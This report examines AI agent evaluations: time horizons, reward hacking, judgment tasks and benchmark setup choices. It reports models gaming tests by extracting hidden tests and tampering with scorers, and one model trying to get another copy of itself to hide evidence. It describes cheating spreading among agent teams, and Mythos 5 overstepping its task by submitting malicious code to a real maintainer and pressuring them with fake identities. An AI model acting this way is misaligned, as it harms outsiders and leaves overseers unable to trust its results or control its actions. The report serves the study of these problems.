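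Of the 252 best solutions, one for each model on each task, only three used an approach the researchers considered new, while 111 combined several established techniques. The three came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, none of which had the highest average score. Another model first classified the solutions, and people reviewed only those it had marked as new, so they could have missed a few. The tasks also rewarded better scores but not originality, so an engineer under the same rules would probably use known techniques too.

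## When a run is scored as a success but should not be

A scoring program usually checks a stand-in for the work, such as a set of tests or a stored answer, and an agent can sometimes pass the check without doing the work. Suppose the task is to write a program that converts dates, and the scorer tries it on five of them. An agent that can see the tests could write a program that recognises those five dates and prints the expected answers. The program would pass but be useless for any other date. Agents have also rewritten the tests or tampered with the scoring code. Researchers call this cheating, or reward hacking.

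In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. An agent that makes an honest attempt but writes a bad program has not cheated if the program passes weak tests, although its run is also wrongly scored as a success. The boundary is less clear when the instructions don't mention a shortcut. For instance, many people would call Claude Opus 4.5's use of the airline loophole good work.

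### How evaluators look for cheating

METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. An unflagged cheat still counts as a success, which matters most on the longest tasks because there are so few of them. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. At six runs per task, a model has 30 runs at that length, so a few missed cheats could noticeably raise its success rate on those tasks.

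Detectors also flag honest work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used a program to flag possible cheating from the submitted code and test results. Language models then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest, without being told which experimental condition each came from. The random tenth was included to look for cheating the detector had missed. The models confirmed 78% of the flags in the first experiment and more than 99% after Vaid revised the detector.

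Vaid's tasks also made cheating unusually easy to recognise. They come from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems in which one visible test expects a wrong answer. Since a correct program fails that test, an agent that passes it has almost certainly cheated. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. This is a good way to measure how readily a model cheats, but it can't be used to detect cheating on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution and a cheat can both pass.

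### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its January 2026 suite, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. On another, it obtained hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

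| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. No choice of curve or correction to the human times changes a horizon nearly as much. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the standard rule, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, but far ahead of it if cheating counts as success.

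METR had to use other evidence to decide which figure was closer to the truth. It concluded from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, which makes 270 hours very hard to believe. That conclusion depends partly on OpenAI's own numbers, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

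### Why leaving out the cheating runs biases the result

Leaving out the suspect runs can make an agent look more reliable than counting them as failures would. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at a 16-hour task. It completes the task honestly in three, fails honestly in two and cheats in five. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating runs are left out and 30% if they count as failures.

| Treatment of the five cheating runs | Successes counted | Success rate |
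|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Leave out | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Count as successes | 8 of 10 | 80% |

The 60% is correct only if the agent would have completed three of those five runs without cheating, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. If it would have completed just one, its real success rate is 40%. Leaving out the five runs then overstates the rate by 20 percentage points, while counting them as failures understates it by 10.

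There is some evidence that agents cheat when they are stuck. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. But an agent might also take a shortcut just because it noticed one, on a task it could have finished properly. Counting that run as a failure hides real ability. The scores don't show what an agent would have done without the shortcut, so an evaluator has to close the loophole and run the task again to find out.

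The problem is worse when an agent cheats in every usable run of a task, because the task then drops out of the calculation. Sol did this on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about its horizon. METR had to extend the curve from the remaining tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time human work. That figure is a result of missing data, not evidence that Sol can do a five-year job.

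### Evidence of skill, or a result nobody can use

There is a reasonable case for giving some credit for cheating. Getting at a hidden set of tests takes skill, and someone assessing whether a model could break into computers should want to know about it, because attackers also use routes the designers didn't intend.

If an agent passes a 20-hour task by using an exploit that an expert could find in an hour, it has shown that it can do an hour of security work, but counting the run as a success would credit it with 20 hours of software engineering. This is the main reason to distrust the 270-hour figure even as a measure of raw capability.

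A program that converts only five dates is useless to someone who asked for a date converter. The right scoring rule therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | How to treat cheating |
|---|---|
| How often will a user get the work they asked for? | Count it as failure |
| Could the model do the work if it had no way to cheat? | Close the loophole and repeat the run |
| How often can the model get past this check by any means? | Count it as success |

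METR's standard rule suits someone deciding what to delegate, so 11.3 hours is the most useful of Sol's three horizons for that purpose. It may still be inaccurate for a particular user, because METR believes that the wording of the task and the scaffold's instructions affect how often a model cheats.

METR found Sol's misconduct somewhat reassuring. The cheating was overt, and OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these incidents, it would probably also catch worse ones. A later model that appeared to misbehave much less could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating is therefore reassuring only if the evaluator has reason to think the detection still works.

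### How one cheat spreads through a group

An agent in one METR run can't see what happened in another, but companies also use agents in teams that read and build on each other's work. Vaid tested whether cheating spreads in such teams, in 17 preregistered experiments (with the design and analysis fixed in advance) involving 20,111 agents. Most of them used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

When working alone, 7% of Luna agents cheated. In the teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

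That contrast probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because a record is more likely to contain no cheats when the problem is hard to cheat on. A later experiment avoided this bias by controlling how many accepted cheats appeared in the record.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

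The effect is still large. Luna's starting rate was 44%, compared with 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions included a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents with no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated when they had read that sentence, and 4 of 68 cheated when they had not. METR's suspicion about wording therefore seems justified.

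An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the code cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents permission and a working method, and that rejecting a cheat removes only the permission. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

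Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so models do not inevitably copy cheats they see. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

An evaluator who tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how much they will cheat together. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, at least one will cheat in 69% of teams. Once the system accepts that cheat, most of the other agents may copy it. Sixteen passes from such a team could all come from the same cheat, so they are closer to one observation than to 16. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which would also keep many cheats from becoming approved examples for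 other agents to copy.

It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and nearly all the tasks had a test that agents could not pass honestly, whereas teams with solvable tasks have less reason to copy a cheat.

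### Finishing a task by unacceptable means

An agent can also pursue the real goal in a way its user would never have allowed. This is overstepping, and it should be counted separately because the result may be genuine. For example, the agent that deleted weeks of someone's computation to free disk space did build the software it was asked for.

In the best-documented case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked agents in July 2026 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software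 project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

These attempts failed, but if one had led the agent to the protected data, a scorer that checked only for the data would have recorded a success. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left.

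Nine runs in 43 is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents internet access without telling them to leave outsiders alone, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the conduct, because Mythos 5 sometimes overstepped even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

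During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the situation in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With more of this information, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every replay. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Asking an agent whether an action would be wrong is evidently a poor way to predict whether it will take it.

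The team also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and none of their runs, respectively. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop is real improvement, because the newer models were also much quicker to suspect that their conduct was being tested. GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but when it held back it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier.

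Overstepping its instructions can be enough to keep a model off the market. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human assistance. During such tasks, nobody is watching for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

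GPT-6 Astra, the model it would have replaced, also has a mixed record. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. AISI's scenarios reversed that order, with GPT-6 Astra at 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7%. The results could both be right, because AISI used cybersecurity challenges that began after several failed attempts, a much stronger temptation than most coding jobs offer. GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89% of those runs that the tool results it received were fabricated, so it may not have behaved as it would toward real people.

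## Work that only an expert can judge

An agent can do a task honestly, pass every automatic check, and still produce work that nobody will use. A program can check in a fraction of a second whether a function returns the right date, but it can't easily check whether a new colleague would understand the function's documentation, because documentation is prose and has no answer key.

A verifiable task has a result that a program can check quickly and clearly. A judgment task has a result that only a knowledgeable person can assess, or gives no clear, fast feedback. Most jobs include both kinds. Choosing a research direction is an extreme example of a judgment task, since it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good, and even then nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out.

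### Why training favours checkable work

Much recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This requires judging which attempts succeeded. If a program checks a million attempts at one second each, the checking takes 278 hours of computer time, which a company can spread over many machines. If an expert needs 15 minutes for each, it takes 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. Experts also disagree with one another, so their judgments would give the model a less consistent signal.

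Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024, but warns that progress may have accelerated less on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Most benchmarks that have run long enough for this analysis cover programming and mathematics.

Evaluators prefer checkable tasks for much the same reasons. An automatic test is quick, and they can reuse it on every new model without hiring anyone, so benchmarks tend to measure the work that training improves most. METR calls its own tasks "cleaner" than real work for this reason, and the original time-horizon paper found that agents did worse on the messier tasks.

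A language model could replace the expert as grader in both training and testing. But grading also requires good judgment, so this works only to the extent that models already have the ability the training is meant to improve.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is the best place to measure the gap between test results and expert judgment, because the same code can be both tested automatically and reviewed by a person. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the human-written tests, and METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

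The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs. That is roughly the rate expected of a model with a 50% horizon of about an hour, so the programming itself was no harder than in METR's usual tasks. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions, one per task, and found none that the project could accept without substantial extra work.

| Problem found by METR's reviewers | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed the tests |
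|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, runs that passed had about as many problems as runs that failed. Only four runs passed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the tests revealed little about the rest of the work.

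The rejected code would still save a user time. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the average task from scratch. The saving would be smaller than that difference, because someone also has to read the code and find out what is wrong with it.

This study tested one older model in a basic scaffold, and the reviewers were METR's own staff, who did not maintain either project. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than most software needs. Code of the quality these reviewers rejected would satisfy someone who wants a script to rename some files.

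### What maintainers would accept

A larger study by METR (2026) fixed several of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 code changes that five AI models, released between 2024 and September 2025, had written for 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

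The maintainers reviewed the code much as they would in their ordinary work, without being told which changes came from people. They decided whether to accept each change and gave a main reason if they did not. METR offered a bonus for reviews that other maintainers rated highly.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. The 32% rejection rate for code already in use shows how much a single verdict depends on the reviewer. Counting every rejection of AI code as a failure of the AI would be unfair, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

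Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change passed the tests but did not solve the reported problem or broke something elsewhere in the program. GPT-5 was notably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which test results alone would not have shown.

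METR also calculated time horizons on these problems under both standards.

| Model | 50% horizon, automatic tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The exact horizons in minutes are unreliable because most problems in the benchmark take people a similar time, so the fitted curve has to extrapolate beyond that range. But for the four stronger models, having a maintainer judge the work instead of tests shortens the horizon by a factor of five or more. This difference is as large as many of the disagreements about how to time the human experts.

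The study may be too harsh on agents. They had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas a human developer usually revises a change several times before a maintainer accepts it. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, and does not claim to have found a fundamental limit. However, the study was lenient in asking maintainers to overlook missing tests, which were a fault in all four passing runs in METR's earlier study.

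Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to validate one particular change, so a different but equally good solution may fail them. This seems to be uncommon in SWE-bench Verified, whose makers had people screen the tests. METR's maintainers reviewed AI changes that the tests had rejected on 27 problems, and they found a valid change for only one of those problems. Test errors on this benchmark therefore mostly raise the agents' scores.

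### Research without an answer key

Software has tests that check part of what matters, but in research an agent may first have to decide what to measure.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and on a more open-ended research task. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On the research task, it chose poorly which information to prioritise and which measures of success to focus on, and the wrong measure can make a report useless even if the agent does every later step well.

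METR has since used more of this kind of work. Its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September included Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it (METR, 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful in the evaluation-design task that Kinniment and colleagues reported on in November.

Models had improved, however. A year earlier, METR graded such work "clearly below the bar", and it now grades Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar". None of the designs was good enough to use, so the bar is presumably lower than METR's standard for evaluations it would actually run.

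The graders were also the intended users, so their verdict is more meaningful than a checklist score. But METR's staff have their own ideas about what a good evaluation looks like, and another organisation might have used some of the designs.

In the other judgment task that news coverage describes, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) data set, which was among the five tasks in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes LMCA, which contains 560 short texts that each defend a position, and 1,461 arguments against them, on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI.

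A hypothetical item might argue that nobody should use an AI system whose reasoning they can't follow, and the objection might be that employers can't follow their employees' reasoning either. The model rates the strength of the objection using detailed criteria, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'. The question can be graded because nobody has to settle whether the original claim is true.

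One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments, so a model's score partly measures how often it agrees with Cooper. Other experts rated some of the same arguments and agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them. Because even experts disagree, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with the best possible judgment would score about 85 out of 100. In August, the best models still scored well below that.

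Models did much better on another test in the same collection, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly. The subject is just as abstract, but each question has an answer that two experts checked. Models therefore seem to have less trouble with philosophy itself than with weighing arguments on questions that have no agreed answer.

METR has very few judgment tasks. News coverage of the November results describes two such tasks, while METR's January suite had 228 tasks with automatic scoring. Faisal notes that having so few makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. A model that is good at designing evaluations could appear to have good research judgment in general, and METR would need many more tasks of different kinds to tell the difference.

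### Choosing between research proposals

Research groups also have to decide which projects to fund before anyone has done the work. An evaluator could test how well models make this decision by giving them pairs of proposals and comparing their choices with an expert panel's. In a hypothetical test with 100 pairs, the best model agrees with the panel on 60% of the pairs, and other experts agree with it on 75%.

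A model that guessed would be right half the time, so 60% would be a poor result. It would score at least 60% by chance about 3% of the time, and if ten models guessed, the chance that at least one reached 60% would be about 25%. A score of 60% would therefore be better evidence that models trail people than that they have any skill at the task.

If other experts matched the panel only 75% of the time, that would mean experts often disagree about which proposal is better, and a model could reach 100% only by learning that panel's preferences.

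### Comparing agents with other professionals

Outside software and AI research, the two best-known tests seem to contradict each other. One suggests that models perform nearly as well as professionals, and the other that they can do almost none of a freelancer's work.

The first is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, in 44 occupations that include law, nursing and accounting. Each task comes with the necessary files and requires a finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide presentation. Other people in the same occupation compare the model's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or rate them equal.

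Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the first results, from September 2025. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

These figures count ties as wins for the model, so parity is a score above 50%. If graders called one comparison in ten a tie, two equally skilled people would each win 45% of comparisons and score 55%. The 47.6% was therefore somewhat below parity, while 83% is well above it.

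The second test is the Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025). It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product videos, architectural drawings, small games and 3D models. Evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

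| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | Design, video, audio, 3D models and other media |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| What the reviewer decides | Whether the model's work is at least as good as one professional's | Whether a client would accept the whole project |
| Best result, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

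The kind of work explains much of the difference between the two results. Progress in the models explains little of it, because the results are only about a month apart. A language model can write a report directly, but to edit a video it has to operate unfamiliar software and notice when something looks or sounds wrong. Many of the failed projects had damaged files or missing parts, which a client would notice before judging their quality.

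Success rates also depend on whether a project is judged part by part or as a whole. Suppose a project has five parts, and an agent's version of each is acceptable half the time. If the parts are independent, all five are acceptable in only about 3% of projects. The real figure would be higher, because an agent that does one part well is more likely to do the others well. Still, an agent could be close to a professional on single documents and almost never complete a large project.

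Neither percentage is the share of a job that AI can do. GDPval's tasks give the model everything it needs at the start, whereas a lawyer may spend much of the week finding out what the client wants. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client, and a large share of its projects are in media production, which is a small part of most economies. Its 2.5% result is more than a year old and isn't comparable with GDPval's 83%, which comes from a later model.

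Human graders are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. In GDPval, two experts who compared the same pair of products agreed 71% of the time. GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses a language model instead of human graders. METR suspects that scores on such tests overstate real usefulness, much as SWE-bench Verified scores do.

### Whether the gap is growing

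All this is good evidence that agents are worse at judgment tasks than at verifiable ones of similar length. It is less clear how that gap is changing over time.

Models' judgment may lag behind their other abilities by a roughly constant delay. METR raised this possibility in 2025, after seeing the agent make decent but incomplete progress on documentation and code quality. Two later trends fit it. Grades for evaluation design rose noticeably within a year, and conceptual reasoning scores have risen steadily since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling on rating arguments around August 2027.

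The gap may instead be growing. Training incentives support this view, because a company that can improve its models cheaply on checkable problems will probably do more of that. Faisal takes METR's November results to mean that progress is far slower on work without a checkable answer. But according to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

The two readings may partly describe the same facts in different units. Suppose the horizon on verifiable tasks is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, and that judgment tasks lag exactly a year behind.

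| | Verifiable tasks | Judgment tasks | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 hours | 4 hours | 10 to 1 | 36 hours |
| A year from now | 400 hours | 40 hours | 10 to 1 | 360 hours |

The delay and the ratio stay the same, while the difference in hours grows tenfold. If the pace of progress changes, the ratio changes too. With a doubling time of seven months, a one-year delay is a ratio of about three to one. If the doubling time fell to 3.6 months, the ratio would roughly triple, although work that needs expert judgment would still be one year behind. Anyone who claims that the gap is growing therefore needs to specify whether they mean the delay, the ratio or the difference in hours.

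In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that the gap has grown since June.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, METR had not measured these models' horizons directly, so Naam inferred them from the models' scores on a general index of benchmarks. Second, some jobs that employees give to agents may be impossible, an objection Naam's article discusses in an addendum. If more than a fifth are impossible, no agent can succeed 80% of the time, however short the tasks. A share slightly below a fifth would still hold down the 80% horizon while models improved on the other jobs,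 and the gap would appear to grow for reasons unrelated to judgment.

To find out whether the gap between automatic and expert scores is growing, researchers would need to score the same work both ways for many models over several years. METR's study with maintainers comes closest. Scores from the automatic grader rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than scores from maintainers, which suggests the gap is growing, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be widening, constant or closing. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

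## How developers produce the results they publish

Most people see these scores in a launch post or a system card, the longer report in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. Dartmouth's *AI Model Benchmark Comparison* points out that developers choose which benchmarks to run and what to release. They also choose the test conditions, which can change the same model's score by many points.

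### The settings behind a score

A good scaffold raises a score by giving the model tools or memory that it would otherwise lack. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon* compares two agents playing the same video game. Gemini got nearly twice as far in about 68,000 actions as Claude did in 215,000, but the scaffolds differed so much that nobody could tell which model was better. To compare scores, readers therefore need a list of the agent's tools and need to know whether rival models had the same ones. Meta gives such a list for one set of programming tests, in which the agent had a command line and a tool for viewing and editing files.

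Reasoning effort is how much a model thinks before it acts. More effort usually raises the score, so developers tend to report results at the highest setting, but the highest setting is not always best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 first listed "max" as the model's best setting on Vending-Bench, a long simulation of running a vending-machine business, but Anthropic corrected this to "high" two days later. When a developer tries several settings and publishes the best result, that result is also partly due to luck. Readers should check whether they would pay for the setting used.

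The token and time budget also matters because an agent that can work longer has more chances to repair its mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same overall score of 53, but Argon produced 62,000 tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra 27,000. At the launch discount, Argon was still cheaper, at $1.99 per task against $3.26. Without the discount, which Google planned to end on November 30, it costs $3.98. A score is much easier to interpret alongside the time or cost per task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the time for OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

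A model scores higher if it gets several attempts at each task and any success counts. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out how a program functions without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Averaging over several attempts makes a score steadier without raising it. Meta averages 15 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified, but on ZeroBench it counts a success in any of five. Two percentages from the same developer can therefore mean different things, depending on the number of attempts and how the developer combined them.

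The choice of tasks can raise or lower a score. OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws. Because the model might have learned about old flaws in training, OpenAI also built a version from flaws of the previous three months. The score on that version was 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memorisation may not explain the whole 61-point drop. Dropping tasks can be reasonable, and so can repairing them, as Meta did with three SWE-bench problems that had faulty tests. Readers need to know how many of the test's tasks the developer ran and which version of the test it used.

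Scores in outside rankings also depend on the version of the index. Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.1 Sol at 52 in September and at 55 in November, presumably because the index had changed.

A lenient grader raises scores, and a language model used as a grader may give higher scores to work that resembles its own. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* page shows how much grading varies within one organisation. In a test of office work, a program checks the database after the agent finishes, so a false report of success gets no credit. In a test of making videos from code, Gemini 4 Argon picks the better of two videos, which could favour Google's models. A third test, on data analysis, counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, which lowers the score.

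The last part of a published comparison is the human figure. A slow or poorly motivated expert makes an agent look better, and so does a generous rule for ties, like the one in GDPval. Some human figures are only estimates. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) relays Google's report that the team behind its Chrome browser used Argon to finish months of restructuring work in weeks. The team presumably didn't also do the work without Argon, so "months" is a guess at how long that would have taken. To judge a human figure, readers need to know who the people were, whether anyone timed them, and whether they could use AI.

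### One result from each of three new models

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and cost less than a third as much to run. It also beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. Both comparisons are with other models, so they don't show how a professional would do on the same tasks.

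Claude Fable 5.2's result on the same test leaves out nine tasks in which a fallback model took over. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page explains that such switches happen when the company's safeguards flag a query about cybersecurity or biology, which a less capable model then answers. Leaving out the nine tasks is fair for measuring Fable 5.2's own ability, but it overstates the performance a customer would get, because the customer gets the fallback model too.

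If a hypothetical test had 100 tasks and nine were left out, a model that completed 60 of the remaining 91 would score 66%. With the nine included, it would score between 60%, if it failed them all, and 69%, if it completed them all. Leaving out nine tasks could therefore shift the score on a test of this size by about as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's lead, but it would hardly change the score on a much larger test.

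Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different levels of safeguards. A high cybersecurity score for Mythos is therefore a poor guide to what a Fable customer could do.

Google's main long-task result for Gemini 4 is Argon's score of 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software jobs. *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push* (Cross, 2026) notes that Artificial Analysis ranks Argon several points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 overall. *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that Argon beat GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE. Both comparisons are with other models rather than human experts. The 智东西 article also cites a Bloomberg report that some Google employees find Gemini 4 weaker in real work than on benchmarks,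 especially in some kinds of programming.

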